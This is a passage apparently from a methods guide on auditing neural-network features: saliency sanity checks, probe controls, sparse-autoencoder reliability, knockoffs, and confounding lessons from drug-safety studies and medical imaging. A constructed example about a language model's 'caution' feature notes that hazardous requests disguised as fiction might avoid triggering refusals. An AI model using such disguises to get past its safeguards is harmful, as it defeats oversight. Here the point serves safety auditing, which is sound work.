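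A saliency map should change when the network's weights are replaced with random values. Plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes with each pixel, passed this test, as did GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its map of a bird hardly changed even when every weight was random, and it looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. If a map still highlights a metal token after the weights are randomized, the token's sharp edges are probably the reason.

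The result of the test depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. An auditor should therefore run the test on the images in the audit rather than rely on a published list of good and bad methods.

A method that passes can also raise false alarms. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on images with a planted signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. On hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty. To measure reliance, they added the signal to images that the classifier had put in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. Classifiers that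 switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on the signal. Those that switched less than 10% of the time for each of the three signals counted as normal.

They then compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table shows the similarity for images with a tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0.

| Method | Hand X-rays, relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal | Dog photos, relies on tag | Dog photos, normal |
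|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the normal classifier's gradient maps were more similar to the ideal map than were those of the classifier that used the tag. Part of the similarity may come from large areas that are dark in both the gradient and ideal maps, but an analyst who saw the tag highlighted would have had little basis for telling the two classifiers apart.

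Concept activation vectors gave fewer false alarms in this study. (They did worse in the lens experiment of Rane and colleagues, probably because the artifact there was correlated with melanoma in the audit images.) They detected the tag and the stripes when the analyst tested for them by name, but detected the blur less reliably. An analyst who tested only ordinary clinical concepts could not tell from the scores that anything was wrong.

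Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. When participants had not been warned about spurious signals, their median rating for classifiers that relied on one was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three types of explanation. So explanations made people slightly more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among participants who had been warned, the median fell to 2 with concept vectors and stayed at 3 with the other two types.

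Related studies from 2021 reached similar conclusions, though they don't replicate the experiment with people. Adebayo and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues found saliency methods failed on artifacts that are hard to see, and that Bastings and colleagues found how well the methods worked on text depended on the task and the shortcut. These methods are better suited to checking a suspected shortcut than to finding one nobody has thought of.

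### Control tasks for probes

A flexible probe with enough data can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input, so high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned during its own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this and tested it on ELMo, an early language model.

Their real task was to predict the part of speech of each word, out of 45 options. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. Nothing about grammar helps with this task. A probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined

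selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one could memorise nearly everything. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's first and second layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first.

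Accuracy on the control task depends on both the probe and how easily the activations reveal the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.5% accuracy on randomly assigned parts of speech. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is a warning, but it isn't enough to tell whether the probe or the representation is responsible.

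The random labels should also follow whatever structure the probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning recover it more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUC exceeded the second control's by 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B and by 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B, so the real probes were detecting more than position.

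With X-rays, a probe might identify the patient instead of detecting the token. If some patients have several images, an auditor could give each patient a random label, train a probe to predict the labels, and test it on new images of the same patients. If it predicts the labels well, it is recognising patients, and the token probe may have learned which patients had a token in the same way.

In an audit, high selectivity is not enough to show that a representation encodes a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that the representation does. But random labels have no correlation with the disease, so this control cannot detect a probe that predicts an artifact from signs of the disease. The probe that found a lens in a classifier trained without lenses could well have passed this control.

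### Names for the features of a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how informative a good score for an SAE feature's name is. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model named 100 features from each SAE. It then received texts with certain words marked and judged, from the name alone, whether the feature was active on those words.

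For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, but for the smallest, the random versions scored lower. In a further control, each occurrence of a word received fresh random noise as its input, and the scores fell to near chance. This suggests that random networks score well because they convert the same word into similar activations each time. An SAE can then find features that respond to single words, and such features are easy to describe. For example, one feature of an untrained network responded to "papers", and another to "trainers".

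A feature's name can suggest more than the feature responds to. In a network with entirely random weights, one feature responded to the word "Christian", but its name described nouns "often related to religion or technology". Two of its three strongest examples were about Hans Christian Andersen, and the third was about Christian leaders. An auditor looking for religious bias might well have flagged this feature. Another feature responded to "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, but its name referred to people or entities with authority over something.

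Heap and colleagues found a measure that does distinguish the networks. If p(w) is the share of a feature's activity that falls on word w, the entropy

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

is zero for a feature that responds to a single word and rises as its activity spreads over more words. In trained networks, entropy increased in later layers, while in random ones it stayed low. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different words and still matched their names. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs miss what a network has learned, only that an average naming score cannot show that they found it.

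A copy of an X-ray classifier with randomized weights would probably also have features that respond to bright metal shapes, so finding a feature for metal tokens in the trained classifier is weak evidence that it learned anything about them during training. The auditor can test whether the feature's name is accurate on new images, including some that activate the feature only weakly and some with other metal objects.

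### Chance matches in a large dictionary

Suppose an auditor tests each of the 12,288 features in Fel and colleagues' SAE for a link with some attribute, and none is actually linked to it. At the usual 5% significance level, about 614 will appear linked anyway.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that features in a large dictionary can match concepts even when the SAE hasn't learned their directions. The paper compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed at its random starting values, using 73,728 features and a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. One test picked the single feature that best matched a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, and used it to classify new texts. The fully trained SAE and the one with random directions both scored 0.70, and the one with random activation patterns scored 0.65. Guessing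 would score 0.50.

The headline comparison uses a milder restriction that lets each direction move but requires it to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) This version scored about the same as ordinary SAEs on naming (0.87 against 0.90) and on targeted edits of the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). But the baseline is only partly random, because a direction within this limit can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful one. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62. The results are a good reason to distrust the metrics, but they are weaker evidence that SAEs learn nothing.

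### Model-X knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every feature its own decoy, to address chance matches. The study used Pythia-70M's activations on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 features and then took three steps.

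1. **Build the decoys.** Each feature gets an artificial copy, or knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features as the original does. Swapping any feature with its knockoff should leave the joint distribution of all 1,024 columns unchanged. The procedure never uses the sentiment labels, so a knockoff can't contain any information about them beyond what the real features already provide.

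2. **Compare importance.** A logistic regression predicts the label from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero. If β is the coefficient of feature j and β̃ that of its knockoff, then

   W = |β| − |β̃|.

   A feature that adds nothing to the others is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative.

3. **Choose the threshold.** Because of this symmetry, the number of features with W below −t is an estimate of how many useless features have W above t. The method picks the smallest t for which

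   (1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.10.

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features reached it. At most 11 features can have had a W of −0.158 or less, because (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would raise the ratio above 10%.

The 10% is the false discovery rate, the average share of selected features that would be false positives if the whole procedure were repeated many times. Any particular set of 129 could therefore contain more than 13 false positives. The guarantee also requires accurate knockoffs. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but SAE features are never negative and mostly zero (one of the ten highest-ranked was active in only 5.2% of cases), so the actual rate could differ from 10%.

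Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. Two features that carry the same information can both miss the threshold because neither adds much to the other. Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative values of W as a sign of misleading features, but the method treats these values as ordinary noise and uses them to set the threshold.

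### Why a feature that passes may still be confounded

The knockoff test asks whether a feature X is associated with the label Y once the other tested features are known. Its null hypothesis is

Y ⊥ X | all the other tested features,

and nothing in it mentions an effect. In the made-up data from North and South, the token was associated with pneumonia only because of the hospital. Suppose one feature tracks the token perfectly and no other feature reveals the hospital. With enough images, the token feature would pass. If another feature identified the hospital perfectly, the token feature would add nothing and should usually fail. The token has no effect on pneumonia in either case.

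The test also doesn't show whether Pythia relies on a feature, because Y was the label people gave the reviews, not Pythia's output. An auditor could use the model's output as Y, which would come closer to testing reliance, but a feature in an earlier layer might influence both the tested feature and the output. Enkhbayar acknowledges that a feature associated with the task may not be causally important and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

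Other selection methods have the same weakness. *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 methods on data generated from a causal diagram in which 7 variables caused the outcome and another 74 were only correlated with it. No method was clearly better than the others at separating the causes from the correlated variables. The best, TreeSHAP, ranked an average of two of the seven causes among its top seven variables. DeepPINK, which uses knockoffs, ranked none there, but its network predicted the outcome no better than chance, so this isn't a fair test of knockoffs.

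### Changing the dictionary

A flag can also depend on the particular SAE, for example on its size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because training rewards the SAE for using few features at a time, and a blue square then activates one feature instead of two.

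Similarly, a larger SAE for an X-ray classifier might replace a token feature with two, one for a token beside cloudy lungs and one for a token beside clear lungs. The first would be strongly associated with pneumonia. An analyst who noticed the token in that feature's top images might call the feature spurious, although it also responds to cloudy lungs, a real sign of disease.

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. The SAE with 1,536 features had 657 that closely matched nothing in the 768-feature SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". They also trained a second SAE to break down the features of a large one. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Such breakdowns explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions.

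Even SAEs of the same size learn partly different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even a well-named feature could depend on the seed. One feature, for articles and other common words in legal language, had a naming score of 0.91, but its counterpart under the other seed had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.27 and a very different name.

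Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, turn this into a score for each feature. They trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seed, chose one, and computed for each of its features

p̂ = (number of other SAEs with a similar feature) / 95,

where "similar" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75, and most features appeared in nearly all the SAEs or almost none. This is much better than the overlap Paulo and Belrose found, but the SAEs were smaller (16,384 features), the model was different, and the matching rule was looser.

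Removing features that appeared in at most 5% of the SAEs damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to compensate for their being active less often. But together, these rare features occupied much the same region of activation space under every seed. A flagged feature with a low p̂ may therefore be an arbitrary piece of a real region, so the auditor should test the whole region before dismissing the flag.

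### Changing the unit

Paulo and Belrose explain that researchers turned to SAEs because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to name. Neurons still have an advantage for an audit because they are part of the network itself. An analyst can misname a neuron, but its existence does not depend on the seed or size of an SAE. A classifier computes the same output however an analyst divides up its activations. If it relies on the token, that reliance should be detectable with neurons, SAE features or a probe direction, though it may be concentrated in one unit of one kind and spread over twenty of another.

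An auditor could repeat the analysis with three seeds, with an SAE of half the size and one of double the size, and with individual neurons instead of SAE features. Since the units will rarely match one to one, the auditor should compare the images they respond to. For each version, the auditor finds the unit or small group of units that best separates images with a token from images without one at the same hospital, then checks on new images whether the versions agree. If the flag appears in only one SAE, it is probably an artifact of that SAE. If it appears in every version, the choice of SAE is unlikely to explain it. However, every version used the same images, so a cue that always accompanies the token would produce the same agreement.

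## Check whether the feature responds to a risk rather than causing it

A feature can pass all of these checks and be strongly associated with a bad outcome without contributing to it. It may become active when the outcome is already likely, and may even help prevent it. Drug safety researchers have the same problem, because doctors give drugs to people who are already ill.

### Indication, severity and reverse causation

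Some studies have linked fluoroquinolones, a class of antibiotics, to uveitis, an inflammation of the eye. But infections can also cause uveitis, and infections are the reason doctors prescribe antibiotics:

fluoroquinolone ← infection → uveitis.

People on the drug would therefore have more uveitis even if the drug were harmless. This is **confounding by indication**, which happens when the reason for a treatment also affects the risk of the outcome.

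In **confounding by severity**, the treatment depends on how ill the patient is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of insulin, which doctors often prescribe in the later stages of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high. If a study compared insulin users only with other diabetics, everyone would have the same indication, but the insulin users would still be sicker.

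Epidemiologists disagree on whether confounding by severity is separate from confounding by indication. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases*, a review of 117 articles, counts severity as a form of confounding by indication. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a reporting standard by Langan, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), lists the two separately, along with contraindication, where doctors withhold a drug from people at risk. An auditor should check for indication and severity separately, because a comparison that removes one can leave the other.

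In **reverse causation**, the outcome or its early signs lead to the exposure. Someone might mistake the first pains of a heart attack for heartburn and take an acid-reducing drug. The records would then show a heart attack soon after the drug, although it had started before. The remedy is to establish whether the exposure or the outcome came first.

### Active comparators

To reduce confounding by indication, researchers can compare a drug with an **active comparator**, another drug for the same condition, instead of with no treatment. *Overcoming time-varying confounding in self-controlled case series with active comparators* (Schultze, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compares fluoroquinolones with cephalosporins, another class of antibiotics. It also compares thiazolidinediones, diabetes drugs suspected of causing fractures, with sulfonylureas, another class of diabetes drugs.

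Their analysis included only people who had the outcome, and compared each person's risk after a prescription with the same person's risk at other times. This controls for stable traits such as genes, but not for infections, which come and go. The table gives rate ratios with 95% confidence intervals. The uveitis figures are for the first 29 days after the prescription.

| Outcome | Drug of interest | Active comparator | Ratio of the two |
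|---|---|---|---|
| Uveitis | Fluoroquinolones: 1.13 (0.97–1.31) | Cephalosporins: 1.16 (1.04–1.30) | 0.97 (0.81–1.17) |
| Fractures | Thiazolidinediones: 1.50 (1.25–1.80) | Sulfonylureas: 0.70 (0.47–1.05) | 2.14 (1.37–3.33) |

The last column works because both rate ratios have the same denominator:

(rate on drug / rate on neither) ÷ (rate on comparator / rate on neither) = rate on drug / rate on comparator.

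If infection raises the rate of uveitis by the same factor in both groups, the factor cancels out. Few other studies have linked cephalosporins to uveitis, so their ratio of 1.16 probably reflects the infections, and fluoroquinolones did no worse. The link between thiazolidinediones and fractures persisted, but the ratio rose from 1.50 to 2.14 only because the estimate for sulfonylureas was below 1, which could be due to chance or a protective effect. Schultze and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the result for each drug as well as the ratio. The separate results also matter because two equally harmful drugs would have a ratio of 1.

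*Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Her, Rouette and colleagues, 2024) recommends including only people who are starting one of the two drugs being compared, and following them from that day. Long-term users are a selected group because people who had early side effects have often stopped taking the drug. The paper also warns that doctors may give the newer drug to sicker patients, so severity can still confound the comparison.

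Active comparators reduce false alarms but also hide real effects. In *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, Coste, Wong and colleagues (2025) used US insurance claims to try to detect the side effects listed on antibiotic labels. Where there were enough data, the self-controlled case series without a comparator detected 73% of the listed side effects and correctly found no effect for 68% of the drug–outcome pairs with no listed link. With amoxicillin as the comparator, those figures were 45% and 84%. A null result from such a comparison is therefore weak evidence that a drug, or a feature, has no effect.

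### Asthma and deaths from pneumonia

Models that learn from hospital records can pick up traces of what doctors suspected and did. Four well-known cases involve different causal structures.

| Attribute and predicted outcome | Diagram | Role of the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, death from pneumonia | asthma → intensive care → survival | Proxy for treatment |
| Ink on the skin, melanoma | melanoma → suspicious appearance → ink | Consequence of suspicion |
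| Order for a blood test, death | order ← severity of illness → death | Consequence of suspicion |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | pneumothorax → drain | The treatment itself |

None of these attributes confounds its own link with the outcome. In the blood-test case, the confounder is how severe the illness is. Cajas and colleagues' toolkit flags any attribute that a model still encodes among cases with the same label, so it could flag all four without distinguishing between them.

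In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Neural networks had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression because they could see and change its weight for asthma, and they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned.

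Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up a separate, visible curve for each variable, using data on 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. It also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too. Caruana and colleagues suspect that, as with asthma, this is because these patients get earlier or more aggressive care.

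The link between asthma and survival is not spurious in the statistical sense, because asthma led to intensive care and intensive care saved lives. The model goes wrong because it answers a different question from the hospital's. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know

P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)),

but the data show the risk under the usual care. Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma term or having an expert redraw it. Removing it makes asthma count for nothing, which still understates the danger of sending these patients home, and related variables such as wheezing could preserve part of the pattern.

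### Ink marks and blood tests

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious lesion with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested whether these marks affected a melanoma classifier approved for medical use in Europe. The study used photographs of the same 130 lesions without ink, with ink, and with the ink cropped out.

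| Images | Melanomas detected, out of 23 | False alarms, out of 107 benign moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Specificity, the share of benign moles that the classifier correctly cleared, fell from 84.1% to 45.8% with ink and rose to 97.2% after cropping. Because the lesions were the same, differences between patients can't explain the change. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common on melanomas in the training images. The classifier also did better on the cropped images than on the images that never had ink, so something else around the lesions may have caused errors, or the classifier may work better when the lesion fills the image.

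The AUC fell only slightly, although false alarms more than tripled, because AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked. Ink that raises every score by a similar amount leaves that ranking mostly intact. An auditor who compared only AUCs could have missed most of the problem.

Medical records without images can also reflect doctors' suspicions. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 types of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. After adjustment for age, sex and race, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with three-year survival for 233 of the 272, regardless of the result. Having the test was associated with lower survival for 211 of these and higher survival for the other 22, such as cholesterol tests at routine check-ups.

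They then compared how well the results and the timing of the tests predicted survival. Timing was the better predictor for 118 (68%) of the 174 tests where either improved the prediction. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 a.m. unless they are worried about a patient. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained only part of the pattern.

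The hour of a test does not affect a patient's health, so moving the 4 a.m. tests to the afternoon would not save lives. But Agniel and colleagues point out that the timing contains information about how ill patients are and can improve predictions. Test timing can be a sensible input for a model that predicts deaths on the ward, but a poor one for a model meant to alert doctors to patients they are not yet worried about.

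### Chest drains

Zech and colleagues warned that a classifier that relies on drains could miss untreated patients. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for groups of patients whose results are hidden by an average score. Their pneumothorax classifier had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without.

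Later studies have found the same pattern in newer models. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested several on small pneumothoraces, which are hard to see. Most models classified well when the image showed a chest tube, but when it didn't, simple classifiers trained on the models' features did no better than guessing. The models outlined the pneumothorax poorly with or without a tube. This suggests that the good classifications depended on the tube, although outlining is a harder task.

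*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) examined six models trained to match X-rays with text, and all six did better on images with drains. But when Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues trained a probe on one of these models, they found only a small gap, with an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without (*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, 2026).

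The probe may have used drains even though the gap is small. Pedersen and colleagues appear to have compared diseased and healthy lungs separately among images with drains and images without them. Detecting drains cannot help to rank the images within either group, because all of them have a drain or none do. The figures below, calculated from the numbers of images in their test set, are for an imaginary classifier that detects drains perfectly and nothing else.

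| Comparison | AUC, patients with a drain | AUC, patients without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Against healthy lungs with the same drain status | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Against all healthy lungs | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The first comparison would show no gap for a classifier that relies only on drains. An auditor who wants to measure reliance should therefore use the same healthy images for both groups. This second comparison still has a weakness, because patients with drains may have larger pneumothoraces that are easier to see.

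The drain labels were also a problem. For images without pneumothorax, the labels came from another network, which marked 46% of those images as having a drain. Of five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected, three had a drain that the labels missed. Such errors put images in the wrong group and can hide a real difference between the two groups.

Drains are only one sign of what doctors already knew about a patient. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used notes from earlier hospital stays to estimate each patient's risk before the X-ray. They then tested the image classifier on pairs of patients with similar prior risk, only one of whom had the condition. The classifier did substantially worse on these pairs than on the original test set.

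They also reweighted the full test set so that prior risk C no longer predicted the label Y, using

weight = P(Y = y) / P(Y = y | C = c).

Suppose 10% of all patients have a condition, and one patient's risk, predicted from the notes, is 40%. That patient's image gets a weight of 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 if the condition is present and 0.90/0.60 = 1.5 if it is absent. Performance also fell with this weighting, but by less. The classifier may have been inferring the patient's history from the image. Wang and colleagues could not rule out the alternative explanation that diseased and healthy lungs are harder to tell apart in high-risk patients.

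### A caution feature in a language model

These cases all come from medicine. Applying the same reasoning to language models is an argument by analogy, and the numbers below are constructed.

Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 transcripts from a language model and finds that an SAE feature named "caution about dangerous requests" is more active in those with harmful outputs. The auditor counts the feature as active in a transcript if it activates at any point, and sorts the transcripts by whether the prompt was hazardous.

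| Prompts | Harmful outputs, feature active | Harmful outputs, feature inactive | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 80 of 800 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.25 |
| Harmless | 2 of 200 (1%) | 88 of 8,800 (1%) | 1.0 |
| All | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 168 of 9,000 (1.9%) | 4.4 |

Overall, harmful outputs are 4.4 times as common when the feature is active as when it is inactive. Among hazardous prompts alone, they are only a quarter as common when it is active. The overall comparison is misleading because the feature is active mostly on prompts that are already hazardous, just as antibiotics are taken mostly by people who are already ill. Hazardous prompts make up 80% of the transcripts with the feature active but only 2% of the others.

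If the ratio of 0.25 is causal, removing the feature would raise the harmful outputs on hazardous prompts from 160 to 400, and the total from 250 to 490. An analyst who saw only the bottom row might still recommend removing it. The bottom row is useful for monitoring, because a reviewer who can read only 1,000 transcripts would find far more harmful outputs by choosing those where the feature is active than by choosing at random.

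An auditor could also make the opposite mistake, as with asthma. A feature for an extremely dangerous topic could be associated with fewer harmful outputs because the model has learned to refuse almost all such requests. That wouldn't mean the topic is safe or the refusals are unnecessary.

### Stratify by the trigger

The table already separates hazardous from harmless prompts, which adjusts for the indication. Whoever labels the prompts should do so without seeing the outputs, so a harmful output can't influence the label.

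Each row also needs enough harmful outputs to estimate its ratio precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.33 for the hazardous prompts, but from about 0.25 to 4.0 for the harmless prompts, because there were only two harmful outputs with the feature active. The ratio of 1.0 is therefore weak evidence about whether the feature matters on harmless prompts.

Grouping all hazardous prompts into a single category can also leave confounding by severity. If the feature responds most often to the worst requests, and these are the hardest for the model to handle safely, then the ratio of 0.25 understates how protective the feature is. An auditor could sort the prompts into several levels of hazard and calculate the ratio within each.

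Confounding could also work in the opposite direction, making the feature look protective when it isn't. Suppose the 800 hazardous prompts with the feature active are plainly worded and the other 200 are disguised, for example as fiction. The disguise might keep the feature from activating and also keep the model from refusing. If plain requests lead to harm 10% of the time and disguised ones 40% of the time, the table would be the same even if the feature had no effect.

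To distinguish these explanations, the auditor needs plain prompts that don't activate the feature and disguised prompts that do. Epidemiologists can compare patients who have the same recorded illness but take different drugs. The auditor can't make the same comparison with a single prompt, because its activations before the response never vary. The auditor can only compare different prompts, which may differ in other ways too.

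### Compare with another feature that responds to the same trigger

An auditor can avoid labelling every prompt by using a second feature as the active comparator. Suppose the model also has a feature for dangerous topics, which responds to hazardous prompts about as often as the caution feature but has no effect on the output. Both features can be active at once, so the auditor keeps only transcripts where exactly one is active.

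| Active feature | Harmful outputs, hazardous prompts | Harmful outputs, harmless prompts | Harmful outputs, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution only | 16 of 160 | 2 of 200 | 18 of 360 (5.0%) |
| Dangerous topic only | 64 of 160 | 2 of 200 | 66 of 360 (18.3%) |

The ratio is now 0.27, close to the 0.25 among hazardous prompts. The auditor could have calculated it from the last column alone. Both groups contain the same proportion of hazardous prompts, so the trigger no longer distorts the comparison. On its own, the topic feature would have looked even worse than the caution feature, with a crude ratio of 9.8, although by construction it has no effect.

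The comparator has the same weaknesses here as in drug studies. If the topic feature recognises disguised requests and the caution feature doesn't, the two groups again contain different kinds of hazardous prompt. If both features promote harmful outputs equally, the ratio will be 1. An auditor should therefore report the result for each feature separately, and preferably try several comparators. Using a comparator can also discard most of the data, and this comparison uses only 720 of the 10,000 transcripts.

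### Check the order of activation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A feature's activity at one token can affect higher layers at that token and anything later in the text, but nothing earlier. If the caution feature first becomes active halfway through a harmful answer, it did not cause the model to start that answer.

Counting the feature's activity anywhere in the transcript mixes causes with consequences. The model's own harmful text could activate the feature, making the feature look harmful. A refusal that mentions danger could also activate it, making it look protective.

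Suppose that for 350 of the 800 hazardous prompts in the first table, the feature became active only after the response had begun. Of those 350 responses, 30 were harmful and 320 were refusals. If the auditor counts only activity before the response, the feature is active for 450 hazardous prompts, with 50 harmful outputs (11%), and inactive for 550, with 110 harmful outputs (20%). The ratio of the two rates rises from 0.25 to 0.56, which means that much of the apparent protection came from refusals activating the feature.

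The auditor should use the same cut-off for every transcript, such as the last token of the prompt. Removing late activity only from the harmful transcripts would correct one bias but leave the other. In a long conversation, the auditor could apply the new-user rule and count outcomes from the first turn in which either feature becomes active.

A model also computes its layers in order, so if a probe can already predict a refusal from layer 12 at the last token of the prompt, a feature in layer 20 at that token did not create the information the probe used. The feature may still strengthen the refusal or pass that information on to later layers.

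In their X-ray study, Pedersen and colleagues used 17 probes at successive depths of the network. The probes' confidence rose sharply near the end, which they interpret as a sign of a localised shortcut such as a drain. But confidence rose for pneumothorax images both with and without drains, so the disease itself may simply become easy to detect in the late layers.

The order of events can rule out the caution feature as a cause, but a feature that activates before the output may still not cause it, because a hazardous prompt comes before both and could cause both. To learn whether the feature raises or lowers the risk, the auditor has to ablate it and rerun the same prompts.

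## Intervene on the feature, the input and the training data

Epidemiologists rely on matching and negative controls because they can't run most of the experiments they would like to. An auditor who has the model's weights can ablate a feature and rerun the same inputs in an afternoon, and may therefore consider observational methods a poor substitute for experiments.

This is largely correct for the claim that the network's output depends on the feature. That claim is about the network itself, so changing the feature is the most direct way to test it. If ablation is possible, it makes little sense to reweight ordinary runs instead, as Fotouhi and colleagues did.

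Ablation alone can't test the association claim. Suppose that ablating the metal-token feature lowers a classifier's pneumonia scores by 10 points, and ablating a feature for cloudy lungs does the same. The first feature is a shortcut and the second is a sign of disease, but that difference comes from the hospitals and patients, which editing the network doesn't change. The auditor needs a causal diagram to justify removing one feature and keeping the other.

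Ablation alone doesn't settle the meaning claim either, because the feature's name describes what it responds to in the input, and ablation measures only its effect on the output. If the feature responds to the burned-in text beside the token rather than to the token itself, ablating it would lower the scores just as much.

### Three interventions

An auditor can intervene at three points in the causal diagram.

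| Intervention | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate or steer the feature | The effect of this feature on this model's output | What the feature responds to, and whether the attribute reaches the output by other routes |
| Edit or mask the attribute in the input | The total effect of the attribute on the output, through all features | Which features carry the effect |
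| Retrain with the attribute's link to the label weakened or strengthened | Whether that link leads training to produce a model that relies on the attribute | Whether the original model does so through the flagged feature |

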